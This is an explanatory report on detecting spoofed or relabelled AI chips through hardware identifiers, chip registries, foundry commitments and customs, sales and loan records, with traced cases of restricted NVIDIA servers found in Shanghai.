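# Detecting spoofed or relabelled AI chips through hardware identifiers

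## What identifies an AI chip, and how the identification can be false

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI systems. Most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs. Manufacturers give each chip, and each board, server and rack built around it, an identifier, which is a number that should belong to only one object. An inspector who finds a GPU can compare its numbers with the manufacturers' production and sales records. This comparison is only as reliable as the link between number and object, which somebody who wants to hide a chip, or to pretend they still have one, will try to break.

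Identifying individual AI chips matters now because of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and an export licence typically authorises a shipment to a named user at a named address. Two GPUs of the same model do the same work, so an identifier is needed to tell which one a licence covers. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place that the licence does not allow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU.) The range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that gets discovered is unknown. Reliable identifiers would not remove that uncertainty, but they would let investigators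 trace a chip on the grey market back to its first buyer.

Proposed international agreements on AI are another reason to identify individual chips, because their parties would have to count them. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that finding the hardware comes before every other verification problem, because governments will have little confidence in a treaty while they still suspect there is a large secret data centre somewhere. Without a number for each chip, it is hard to avoid counting one twice or to notice when one goes missing.

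### From wafer to rack

A factory, usually one owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, prints dozens of copies of a data-centre GPU's design onto a round silicon wafer. Each copy is called a die. While the dies are still joined, test equipment checks each one and writes its first identifier into the silicon.

This die identifier is permanent, and engineers usually call it the electronic chip ID, or ECID. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*, it contains the production lot, the wafer number, the die's x and y position on the wafer and the test program used. An invented example is lot 4471, wafer 12, column 31, row 8. No two dies share a position on one wafer, so the identifier is unique without anyone having to assign it. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes the same scheme for one of the company's chips, with the identifier stored in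 64 bits during the device's first test. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the standard behind the ECID, IEEE 1149.1-2013, also has room for the place of manufacture and optional fields for the chip's speed and temperature grade, which would help a buyer catch a slow part sold as a fast one.

Reading the number requires physical access. In the method Cankaya describes, an inspector connects a standard adapter to the four or five pins of a test port on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. According to Semiconductor Engineering, reading the number also requires the right program code, so the designer's cooperation may matter as much as the adapter.

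Changing the chip's identifying number is much harder. Its bits are typically stored in fuses, tiny links that a current can permanently blow. Someone with electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses. According to Cankaya, changing it to a chosen number would require rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that works only on silicon stripped of its package. Stripping and resealing the chip should leave traces. Cankaya suggests testing for leftover acid, but says he found no published demonstration of that test.

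Cankaya's argument holds for the silicon but not for copies of the number. A die identifier isn't secret, so anyone who has read it can print it on a label or have a program display it. Cankaya also infers from industry practice that TSMC's AI chips carry such numbers and that TSMC keeps the list. This inference looks safe, but it isn't based on anything TSMC has published.

After the test, the factory cuts up the wafer, and a packaging firm mounts the die on a substrate, a small base that connects it to external circuits. The substrate has a dot-matrix code, which cameras scan at each step. According to Semiconductor Engineering, when the firm closes the package it marks another barcode on the outside and links it to the substrate's code. One package can hold several dies. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation joins two large ones in a single GPU, so a count of die identifiers can exceed the number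 of GPUs.

The chip also receives a device key, a secret cryptographic key that is held only inside that chip and that the chip can use to sign messages. Three ideas from cryptography explain why this key identifies the chip better than another identifying number would.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard formula computes from any file or message. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a quite different one. For the formulas in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

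A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, in practice from the message's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from that exact message with that secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a signature that passes this check.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The signer's own key may have a certificate from another signer, and so on, in a chain that ends at a root key the checker has already chosen to trust.

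*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security features in NVIDIA's recent GPUs, reports that each GPU has a device identity key stored in a fuse at manufacture. Only a security processor on the chip can read the key, so neither the machine's owner nor NVIDIA's own driver has access to it. Outsiders can see the matching public key in a certificate that chains up to NVIDIA's root. The study infers this from patents, a conference talk and driver code, because the implementation inside the GPU is proprietary. Those sources are inconsistent about which of two on-chip processors does the signing, but this doesn't affect security because both are inside the protected boundary.

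To impersonate the chip fully, then, an attacker needs its key. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and state, relies on that key being hard to get. But according to Semiconductor Engineering, attackers can compromise fuse-based key storage, and a single extracted key would let a fake device sign as the original.

Once a GPU is installed in a computer, software can display another identifier, the UUID (universally unique identifier). The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard tool for inspecting its GPUs, describes the UUID as globally unique and immutable, and notes that it does not correspond to any label on the board. Anyone with an account on the machine can normally read it. The tool also lists a 64-bit "per device identifier". The manual does not specify whether either number derives from the die identifier. The UUID may be immutable in the hardware, but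 an inspector reads it through firmware, a driver and a program, all on a computer that the inspected party runs.

An honest data centre may list more UUIDs than it has GPUs, because an operator can partition a single GPU into several smaller virtual ones. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, states that these partitions have their own UUIDs.

The packaged chip sits on a board, or module, which has a tag showing a serial number of up to 29 letters and digits. Software can also read a serial number from the module, and NVIDIA states that it matches the one on the tag. NVIDIA's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) explains how an administrator with a user name and password can fetch the serial number of every installed GPU over the network, through the server's management interface.

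The tag bearing the serial number can be removed. The electronic copy of the number is harder to alter, though probably not as hard as a fuse. NVIDIA calls the serial number immutable too, but offers the query only for products with an "inforom", a small store on the board that also holds configuration data and error records and so must be writable in normal use. If the serial number is stored there, NVIDIA's safeguards protect it, and those could have flaws that a blown fuse does not. The serial number is also a weak identifier for a chip because it belongs to the board. NVIDIA warns in its manual that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, and recommends the UUID or the slot address to users who want consistency.

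A server manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts several modules in one machine and adds a server serial number, which is printed on a label on the case and usually also stored in memory on the mainboard. Administrators can read both. Repair technicians can generally write the stored copy, because a replacement mainboard has to be given the old number, so the server serial number is among the easier identifiers to change.

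The firm that assembles a rack also gives it a serial number. On NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, nvidia-smi can report the serial number of the chassis that holds a GPU, along with the GPU's slot and tray, so software can locate the chip within the rack. A serial number printed on the rack is weak evidence about any particular chip, because someone can remove every server and leave the labelled rack in place.

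These numbers are more useful in combination, provided that somebody recorded which die went into which module and which module went into which server. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes an industry standard for such records, SEMI E142, whose data model covers the wafer, the multi-die package and the finished system. A mismatch with the records can have an innocent cause, such as a technician replacing a failed module, which leaves the server's number paired with a different set of module numbers. An unfamiliar label doesn't prove much by itself either, because customers may add their own. NVIDIA's manual for the ConnectX-8 network card, for example, gives customers guidelines for placing their labels beside the originals.

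### Six kinds of false identification

Some deceptions disguise a controlled chip as something else so it can cross a border or pass a buyer's compliance check. Others make a missing chip look as if it were still there. The examples below are invented.

- Relabelling is giving a genuine chip or server a false name, model or number on its outside. A trader sends forty servers with controlled GPUs to a port, and the labels on the cases name an older model that needs no licence.
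- Label transfer is moving a genuine label or number onto a different object, such as a non-working replica. A warehouse in Oslo shows an inspector forty server cases with the right labels. The cases are empty shells, and the servers that used to wear those labels are in another country.
- A duplicated identifier is one identifier that appears on two or more devices. The module serial number ending in 0417 turns up in a data centre in Santiago and, the same week, in one in Nairobi.
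- An invented identifier is a number in the right format that no manufacturer ever issued. A company owes the authorities a list of 1,000 GPUs, has 900, and makes up the last hundred serial numbers.
- In false reporting, software or firmware states a model or number which is not the hardware's own. The inspector queries a server and the screen shows an H100 with a plausible UUID, while the card in the slot is a cheap one for video games.
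- In a relay, a genuine chip elsewhere answers for the one under inspection. The inspector in Oslo asks a GPU to sign a message. The computer forwards the request to a real GPU abroad and passes back a perfectly valid signature.

Real schemes can combine these. The forty servers whose labels were moved to the shells in Oslo may travel under new labels, in which case the same operation involves a label transfer for the shells and a relabelling for the servers. Prosecutors have recently accused smugglers of both. Two of the six can also be confused with something harmless. A clerk's typing error can produce a number that no manufacturer issued, and two GPUs on one board may share a board serial number by design. Even when a duplicate has no innocent explanation, it shows only that at least one of the two devices has the wrong number, and the inspector still has to find out which.

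### Three questions for the checks to answer

A checker can find out whether a manufacturer issued an identifier by looking it up in a reference list of those actually issued, without access to the hardware. This check takes little effort and works at any scale, but of the six deceptions it reliably exposes only the invented identifier, and only if the invented number does not happen to match a real one. The shells in Oslo pass the check because every label on them is genuine.

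Checking whether an identifier belongs to a particular piece of hardware requires examining the hardware or communicating with it in a way that a copy could not fake. An inspector can look for signs that a label has been moved, which is easier if the manufacturer made the label tamper-evident, so that removing or altering it leaves a visible or measurable trace. The inspector can also compare the label with the number in the module's memory and, given the means to read it, with the die identifier. A signature from the device key is stronger evidence than any number on a screen. A physical fingerprint, a measurement of small manufacturing differences that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model, may be stronger too. Relabelling, label transfer and false reporting all associate an identifier with hardware it does not belong to, and a duplicated identifier is a sign that this has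 happened.

A diverted GPU can keep its original label, UUID and key, and so pass every identity test, while in a country that its licence did not cover. Detecting this requires a chip registry, a reference list that also records each chip's owner and location and is updated whenever the chip changes hands. Several people have proposed a registry covering the world's AI chips, but none exists, so investigators work with totals, which can reveal a discrepancy but not which chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 has not led to a finding that the chips reached China, and the low end of Epoch's range for diversion in this case is zero.

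Software can supply some of the missing information on location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports on a program that lets data-centre operators see, among other things, where their GPUs are. The program is opt-in, so it is mainly useful to operators with nothing to hide. A relay makes any kind of location check difficult because it returns a real identifier and a valid signature from a chip that is somewhere else. To detect a relay, the inspector needs evidence that the answer came from the GPU in the room.

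## Building the list of identifiers that were issued

No single company has all the information that belongs on a reference list of issued identifiers. A foundry, which makes the silicon, knows which dies it produced but not which servers they ended up in. The trader who sold the server has probably never seen a die identifier. Building the list therefore mostly means joining records that five kinds of firm already keep or could keep.

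| Firm | What it can supply | What an inspector can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Die identifiers, the chip design on each wafer, test results | Whether the silicon's permanent number is real |
| Packaging and test firm | Which dies went into which package | Which finished chip a die belongs to |
| Chip designer | Model name, module serial number, certificate for the device key | Whether the chip needed an export licence |
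| Server manufacturer | Which modules went into which server | Which GPUs should be inside a given case |
| Seller | Buyer, delivery address, date | Who was supposed to have it |

The designer has to supply the model name because designers can sell the same die as several products, with different parts switched off. Export controls depend on the finished product's performance, so the foundry's numbers alone would not show whether a chip was controlled.

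The list should also record which dies failed. Test equipment may write an identifier into a die that the factory then rejects, and someone who wanted a false identifier could take one from a scrapped die. That identifier would pass a check against a list of every die made.

### From a die to a buyer

The records can be linked if each firm writes down two numbers, one for the object it received and one for the object it sent on. In our invented example, the packaging firm records that the die from lot 4471, wafer 12, column 31, row 8 went into package P-8812. The board maker records that P-8812 went onto module 0932, the server manufacturer records that module 0932 went into server S-2207, and the seller records that S-2207 went to a cloud company in Oslo. An inspector who reads that die's identifier in a GPU in another country can follow the records to the Oslo company and ask what happened.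 The inspector can also start from the label on S-2207 and look up which modules and dies should be inside.

The SEMI E142 standard covers the part of this chain from wafer to finished system. For handovers between firms, Cankaya points to a scheme that Zhang and Guin published in 2019, in which each firm signs the die identifier as it passes the chip on, so that a later holder can't rewrite an earlier entry undetected. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training, makes the most recent holder responsible for any wafer or die that goes missing. Shavit is most concerned about the stage after the foundry, because packaging happens at more sites than fabrication.

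The link to the final buyer is the weakest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that NVIDIA typically sells to partners that assemble servers. The partners then sell to users, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. US law punishes an exporter criminally only for wilful violations, which gives companies a reason not to find out too much about who ends up with the chips. NVIDIA's records might show only that S-2207 went to a distributor in Singapore.

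### Repairs, resale and scrap

A complete chain starts to go out of date as soon as the hardware is in use, because operators replace modules that fail. Nobody has published good failure rates for AI chips in data centres, but CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) gives a rough estimate of 5% a year for the A100, an older data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's specification implies a rate of just under 1%, but the report scaled this up because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. At 5%, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 500 a year. If nobody updated the list for three years, about one slot in seven would hold a different module from the one on record.

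If the manufacturer repairs a failed module and sends it to another customer, the GPU changes owners without a sale. A useful repair record therefore includes the date, the identifiers of the removed and replacement modules, and where the removed module went. The destination is easy to omit but matters most, because an operator could report a working GPU as failed, install the replacement and sell the original. A receipt from the manufacturer identifying the returned module would make this much harder.

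When chips are resold, the buyer should confirm the transfer. Otherwise, a seller could record a sale to a customer who never received anything. Confirmation doesn't help if the buyer is involved in the smuggling. CNAS describes a case, reported by the technology news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered around 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the GPUs in case NVIDIA's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the GPUs went to China. A chip registry would have listed the shell company as the owner and Malaysia as the location, and both entries would have been correct until the GPUs left for China.

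Scrapped chips should stay on the list, marked as retired, so that an inspector who finds one of their numbers in use knows something is wrong. Otherwise, an owner could easily remove a working chip from the records by falsely reporting it destroyed. Shavit proposes that the verifying body investigate when one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. An owner could still avoid investigation by falsely reporting a few losses at a time. Requiring owners to hand in dead modules would make this harder, but would add some shipping costs.

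### What TSMC probably knows

The foundry's record is the hardest of the five kinds to replace because it is the only one that starts with the silicon. Cankaya argues that TSMC almost certainly has a complete record for its AI chips and should act now to protect it from tampering.

Part of his case rests on published evidence about the industry standard for die identifiers and TSMC's recent trouble with insiders. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre manufacturing process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC's screens.

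The rest is inference. The archive very likely exists, since a foundry needs this kind of record to trace manufacturing faults. It's less clear that an insider working for smugglers or a government could alter it, as Cankaya fears. Altering a production database requires write access, which is presumably rarer than the read access needed to photograph a screen. But the precaution he proposes is easy enough to be worth taking, even against a fairly unlikely attack.

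As a precaution, TSMC could now publish a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the list without revealing them. Cankaya stresses the timing because once a dispute over missing chips has begun, each side can suspect that someone has already pressured TSMC to change its records. A value published before the dispute would be harder to dismiss.

### How the commitment works

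1. For each die, TSMC picks a long random number, called a salt, joins it to the die identifier and computes the hash of the two together. With a common formula such as SHA-256, the result is 32 bytes long.
2. It puts the hashes in a row, joins each neighbouring pair and hashes the pair. This gives a second row half as long.
3. It repeats the step until one hash is left. This last hash is the root, and TSMC publishes it. The whole structure is known as a Merkle tree.

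With four dies, A, B, C and D, the second row has two hashes, AB and CD, and the root is the hash of those two. To prove later that C is on the list, TSMC reveals C's identifier and salt, the hash of D, and the hash AB. The checker hashes C's identifier with its salt, hashes the result with D's hash to get CD, then hashes AB with CD. If the result matches the published root, C was on the list when TSMC published it. To fake a proof for a die that wasn't on the list, TSMC would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

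The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree for 1,048,576 (2^20) chips has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes (640 bytes at 32 bytes each), plus the identifier and the salt. Doubling the number of chips adds only 32 bytes.

The salts are needed because die identifiers are easy to guess. Suppose a foundry's numbering allows 100,000 lots, 25 wafers to a lot and 60 dies to a wafer. That makes 150 million possible identifiers, and a modern GPU can hash all of them in less than a second. The proof for C contains the hash of D, so without salts anybody who received the proof could try identifiers until one matched, and learn that TSMC had made D. Sequential module serial numbers would be even easier to guess. With a random 128-bit salt, the guesser would also have to find the salt, and there are far too many possible salts to try. Each die needs its own salt, because every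 proof reveals the salt of the die it covers. TSMC must also store the salts safely, since nobody can recompute the root without them.

Anyone with clearance to see the full list can check it by recomputing the root, which takes about two million hashes and very little time. If an insider has deleted a die or altered a number, the result will differ from the published root. An inspector would also use this full check to establish that a number is *not* on the list, which the short proof can't show.

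New chips come out all the time, so Cankaya suggests publishing a new root with each batch and keeping the batch size secret. Outsiders would then need assurance that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. Cankaya models his proposal on Certificate Transparency, a public log that has recorded more than 2.5 billion website certificates since 2013 and has a short proof for this purpose.

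A commitment can't prove that the list was complete. If TSMC left 5,000 dies out before computing the root, the root would still be valid and every proof would still work. The format of the die identifier helps a little, because dies missing from the middle of a wafer would leave visible gaps in the full list, but a whole missing lot might leave none. Cankaya considers this threat contrived, since somebody would have had to plan secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and without any whistleblower noticing. That reply is fair for chips TSMC has already made but weaker for future batches, because each new root is another opportunity to leave dies out, and governments may by then have more reason to want secret chips.

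Evidence that the list is complete has to come from the factory. Shavit counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below as of 2023, and suggests monitoring key machines continuously by video, as nuclear inspectors do with fuel production. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as unlikely that a foundry would make unrecorded "ghost chips", but suggests putting measuring instruments on the production line and searching for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

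Cankaya also presents the foundry record as a way to count chips without trusting either the United States or China. This seems optimistic, because Beijing may not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral, and TSMC's record doesn't cover AI chips from other foundries, including Chinese ones. An agreement covering both countries would need the same kind of commitment from every foundry that can make advanced chips.

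### Who would keep the registry, and for which chips

The foundry's list shows which chips exist. Finding diverted chips also requires a chip registry, and proposals for one differ mostly by whether they are meant to support export controls or an international agreement.

Fist and Grunewald want to catch smugglers, so they would put the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, in charge of the list and include only controlled chips that have left the country. In their later CNAS paper, they propose a simpler scheme, which they say BIS could introduce with its existing budget and powers. Whoever initiates a transaction would tell BIS within a month about any change of owner or location that involves a foreign party or place and more than 100 controlled items. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a study for the research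 group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) also chooses BIS but would register chips from the moment of manufacture. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, also includes a record-keeping power.

Shavit is concerned with international agreements, for which a list of American exports would be of limited use because China would want to know about the chips that stayed in America. He proposes a consortium of governments that would act for all the parties, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include a worldwide registry among the tools for a "pause button" on large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work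 but no fundamental research.

| Proposal | Keeper | Chips covered | What someone must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Consortium of governments | High-end AI chips, with a possible exemption for individuals | Resale, damage |
| CNAS, 2023 | BIS | Exported controlled chips, with a possible exemption for purchases of eight or fewer | Resale, destruction, loss |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Left open | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Transfers, by producers, sellers and resellers |
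| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | BIS | High-end AI chips | Manufacture and transfers, including between foreign companies |
| CNAS, 2025 | BIS | Foreign transactions of more than 100 controlled items | Changes of owner or location |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | A global registry | Advanced chips and other key components | Custody from production to user |
| Ansari, 2026 | Left open | State-of-the-art AI chips | Each stage from fabrication to destruction |

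The leaner CNAS scheme would be the easiest to start but also the easiest to evade, since a smuggler could avoid a report by keeping each order to 100 items. The export category it uses covers computers and circuit boards that contain advanced chips. If a server with eight GPUs counts as one item, a single order could include 800 GPUs without being reported. According to the same paper, smugglers can combine many small orders into a large cluster once the servers reach China.

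Every version that relies on BIS has trouble getting reports from abroad. According to Convergence Analysis, the United States has no precedent for enforcing such reporting when one foreign company sells to another. The US government could extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and cut off companies that refuse to report. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to this as American surveillance. An international keeper would avoid that objection, but governments would first have to agree to create one.

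### Objections to a registry

Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to a registry, ask what privacy interests it would infringe and how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it. They answer that governments already track people crossing borders and many financial transactions (an American business must report cash receipts above $10,000), and that a registry could leave out chips and quantities where individuals' privacy is at stake. Fist and Grunewald's exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer would do this. It would also exempt a typical eight-GPU server, but someone who wanted 10,000 chips would need 1,250 such purchases, which sellers ought to notice. Fist and Grunewald, like Shavit, would allow an exemption only while small purchases remain a small part of the market.

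Companies may worry more about commercial secrecy. An ownership register would show how much computing capacity each AI company has, and a foundry's list of good and bad dies would reveal its yield (the share of dies that work), which foundries guard closely. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar danger with compulsory reports on the use of computing power: the regulator becomes a target for spies, and its staff may later go to work for a competitor. The salted tree protects the foundry well, because TSMC could publish a root without revealing its yields. It protects a working registry only partly, because someone has to read the actual entry to trace a chip from a warehouse to its last owner. The registry's keeper therefore needs strict rules on access whatever cryptography it uses.

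Fist and Grunewald estimated in 2023 that BIS could set up a registry and run a pilot inspection programme for less than $1 million. In 2025 they argued that reporting would be a minor burden for industry too, because large sellers probably track the information already and small ones could report by hand. This is convincing for the first sale but less so for later ones, since they complain in the same paper that exporters know little about their own distribution networks. Checking whether the entries are true would cost more than collecting them. BIS had $55 million for all its export enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Convergence Analysis doubts that BIS could enforce a registry without more money from Congress.

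A registry could still cover the millions of AI chips already in use, even though nobody registered their owners. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that it could start from the identifiers manufacturers already use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest how to fill in the owners: each party declares its chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count the chips, and cameras or on-chip mechanisms then keep track of them.

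If the foundry's record is available, the declarations are useful even if some owners don't declare their chips. Suppose the record shows 1,048,576 working chips of one model and owners declare 980,000. Investigators then have the identifiers of the 68,576 missing chips and, where the chain of records is intact, the last known holder of each. Some will have failed years ago and some will be in storage. Smugglers won't declare theirs, but investigators would recognise the identifiers if those chips appeared in a repair shop or a resale. The missing chips should also matter less over time. Fist and Grunewald cite an estimate that GPU performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so a registry that began with the newest chips would probably cover most of the world's AI computing capacity within several years, even if it never found the old ones.

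## Comparing identifiers with import, export and sales records

No chip registry exists, so an investigator with a serial number has to search for it in records that companies and governments keep for other purposes, such as collecting duty, honouring warranties and securing loans. Most of these records list the type, quantity and value of goods but not their serial numbers. A few do include serial numbers, and in November 2026 journalists and a server manufacturer used such records to trace a rack of restricted chips in Shanghai back to a buyer in Malaysia.

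### The Shanghai rack

Bloomberg found a loan filing describing an NVIDIA GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that weighs more than 1,500 kg. Sending one to China requires a US licence. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and had listed its location as the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data centre in Shanghai.

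Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number from the filing in a public warranty database. The database showed that the number belonged to a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that builds NVIDIA's chips into servers. It didn't list the buyer, and Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who bought the machine or when.

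Gigabyte held a press conference three days after Bloomberg's 27 November report. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, reports that the company had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte didn't name the customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack left Gigabyte as a sample unit, with the required export permits and a signed agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte said it had asked the customer to explain and would stop supplying it if there had been a breach.

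The trace worked because the number was genuine and Gigabyte had recorded where it sent the rack. Shuoyao probably gave the real number because a lender wants to be able to identify its collateral and seize it if necessary. Someone filling in a customs form for smuggled goods, by contrast, has an incentive to prevent identification. An invented number would have matched nothing in the warranty database, and one copied from another machine would have led to the wrong customer.

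The trace has no records between the shipment in late 2025 and the loan filing a year later, so it doesn't show whether the Malaysian customer sold, leased or lost the rack, who moved it, or when it entered China. Gigabyte says it doesn't know. Shuoyao describes itself as a service provider to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

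Bloomberg also worked from documents. A dishonest borrower could copy a serial number from a real label and pledge a rack that had never been in Shanghai. That seems unlikely here, but only an in-person inspection could rule it out, and the inspector should also check that all 72 GPUs are still in the rack.

Bloomberg traced servers in a similar way earlier the same month, using an older filing. According to Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026), a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing pledged 193 servers as security in January 2025. Dell made 22 of them, which contained NVIDIA H800 chips. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Bloomberg checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale, who identified the original buyer as Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore. How the servers got from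 Aperia to Shanghai is again unknown, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. The filing listed another 119 servers as Gigabyte products without identifying their chips.

In both cases the last step required the manufacturer's sales record, which the reporters got through public pressure or a private source. A government investigator could demand that record, at least from a company subject to that government's courts. Gigabyte said on 30 November that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

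### What the records contain

| Record | What it usually holds | Serial number? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import declaration | Description, tariff code, quantity, value, weight, importer | Seldom | Customs authority |
| Export filing | Much the same, plus any licence and the final consignee | Seldom | Exporting government |
| Commercial trade database | Whichever of these fields the provider could obtain | Seldom | Subscribers |
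| Manufacturer's shipping record | Model, date, customer, delivery address | Yes | Manufacturer |
| Warranty database | Model, manufacturer, sometimes dates | Yes | Often anyone who has the number |
| Loan or collateral filing | Description, count, value, location, borrower, lender | Sometimes | Lender, regulator, sometimes others |

Tariff codes, which customs authorities use to decide the duty on a class of goods, are a poor guide to whether a shipment contains controlled chips. NVIDIA classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its separate GPU boards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Taiwan's public statistics give only the first four digits, and heading 8471 also covers laptops and tablets. In these statistics, Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4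 million in March 2023. An increase that large is hard to explain with laptops, so it's a good reason to look more closely at Malaysia, but it doesn't show which shipments, if any, contained controlled GPUs.

Export filings have more detail about who is supposed to receive the goods. The American filing, Electronic Export Information, has fields for the licence, the ultimate consignee and the identification number of a used vehicle. It has no equivalent number field for a server, which may cost several hundred thousand dollars. Adding one would be a modest change, since the manufacturer already has the numbers in a file. It would not have helped in the Shanghai case, because a rack that Gigabyte ships from Taiwan to Malaysia is not exported from the United States and so does not appear in an American filing.

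Companies such as ImportGenius and 52WMB collect shipment records from many countries and sell access to them. These records help show who trades with whom. Reuters used ImportGenius to show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including Gigabyte's server business, while Gigabyte wouldn't say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Nothing Reuters published links these imports to the rack in Shanghai. The importer in the records was Indonesian, while Gigabyte's customer was Malaysian.

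What the databases reveal about chips depends on what the exporter wrote in the description. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that a Vietnamese company had apparently imported servers from Taiwan that were listed in the records as containing restricted NVIDIA chips. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* cites trade records that attribute at least $5.6 billion of exports to Southeast Asia to the server maker Aivres between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. An exporter who has a licence, or believes none is needed, has little reason to hide the chip model.

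Descriptions are much less informative when the shipper wants to avoid scrutiny. The research firm WireScreen examined Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller that was advertising restricted servers to Russian customers. According to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, Runli offered 80 servers containing 640 GPUs in total in October 2026, and said that they were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen found records in 52WMB's data of Runli sending semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over three years, but the records didn't identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen couldn't confirm that any shipment had contained a restricted NVIDIA chip. The advertisements are evidence only of what Runli claimed to have, because resellers sometimes advertise stock they don't have.

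Sometimes the fields in a record contradict each other, and a contradiction is more useful than a vague description. Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the Yangtze River Delta Project, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", which would hold disks. But IBTimes UK reports that the tariff code was for computing servers, and that the price of $264,108 per unit was within the range for servers with Hopper chips, NVIDIA's generation before Blackwell. A clerk could enter the wrong description or code by mistake, but the price is harder to explain as an error because somebody paid it.

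At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. Kezhan separately disclosed 32 servers with H200s, a type of Hopper chip, at the same site. These servers may have been part of the May shipment, but nobody can tell from the documents because the disclosure had no serial numbers. Listing serial numbers in both documents would have settled the question.

Loan filings can be detailed and still omit the serial numbers an investigator needs. The Straits Times article *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports that Reuters reviewed dozens of filings in a registry run by China's central bank and found up to 764 servers and modules. The $270 million total is the value of the assets behind the loans. It doesn't necessarily represent separate purchases, because a company can use one server for two successive loans. Serial numbers would let a reader count such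 a server only once.

One of the leases in that registry covered 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs, and listed their combined computing power as 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is about 0.97 petaflops per GPU, close to the 0.989 that NVIDIA advertises for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 and H800 have the same rating, so the figure points to the Hopper generation but not to a particular model. The figure is also only the borrower's claim. Reuters says the records don't establish that the servers contained banned chips, or how and when they entered China.

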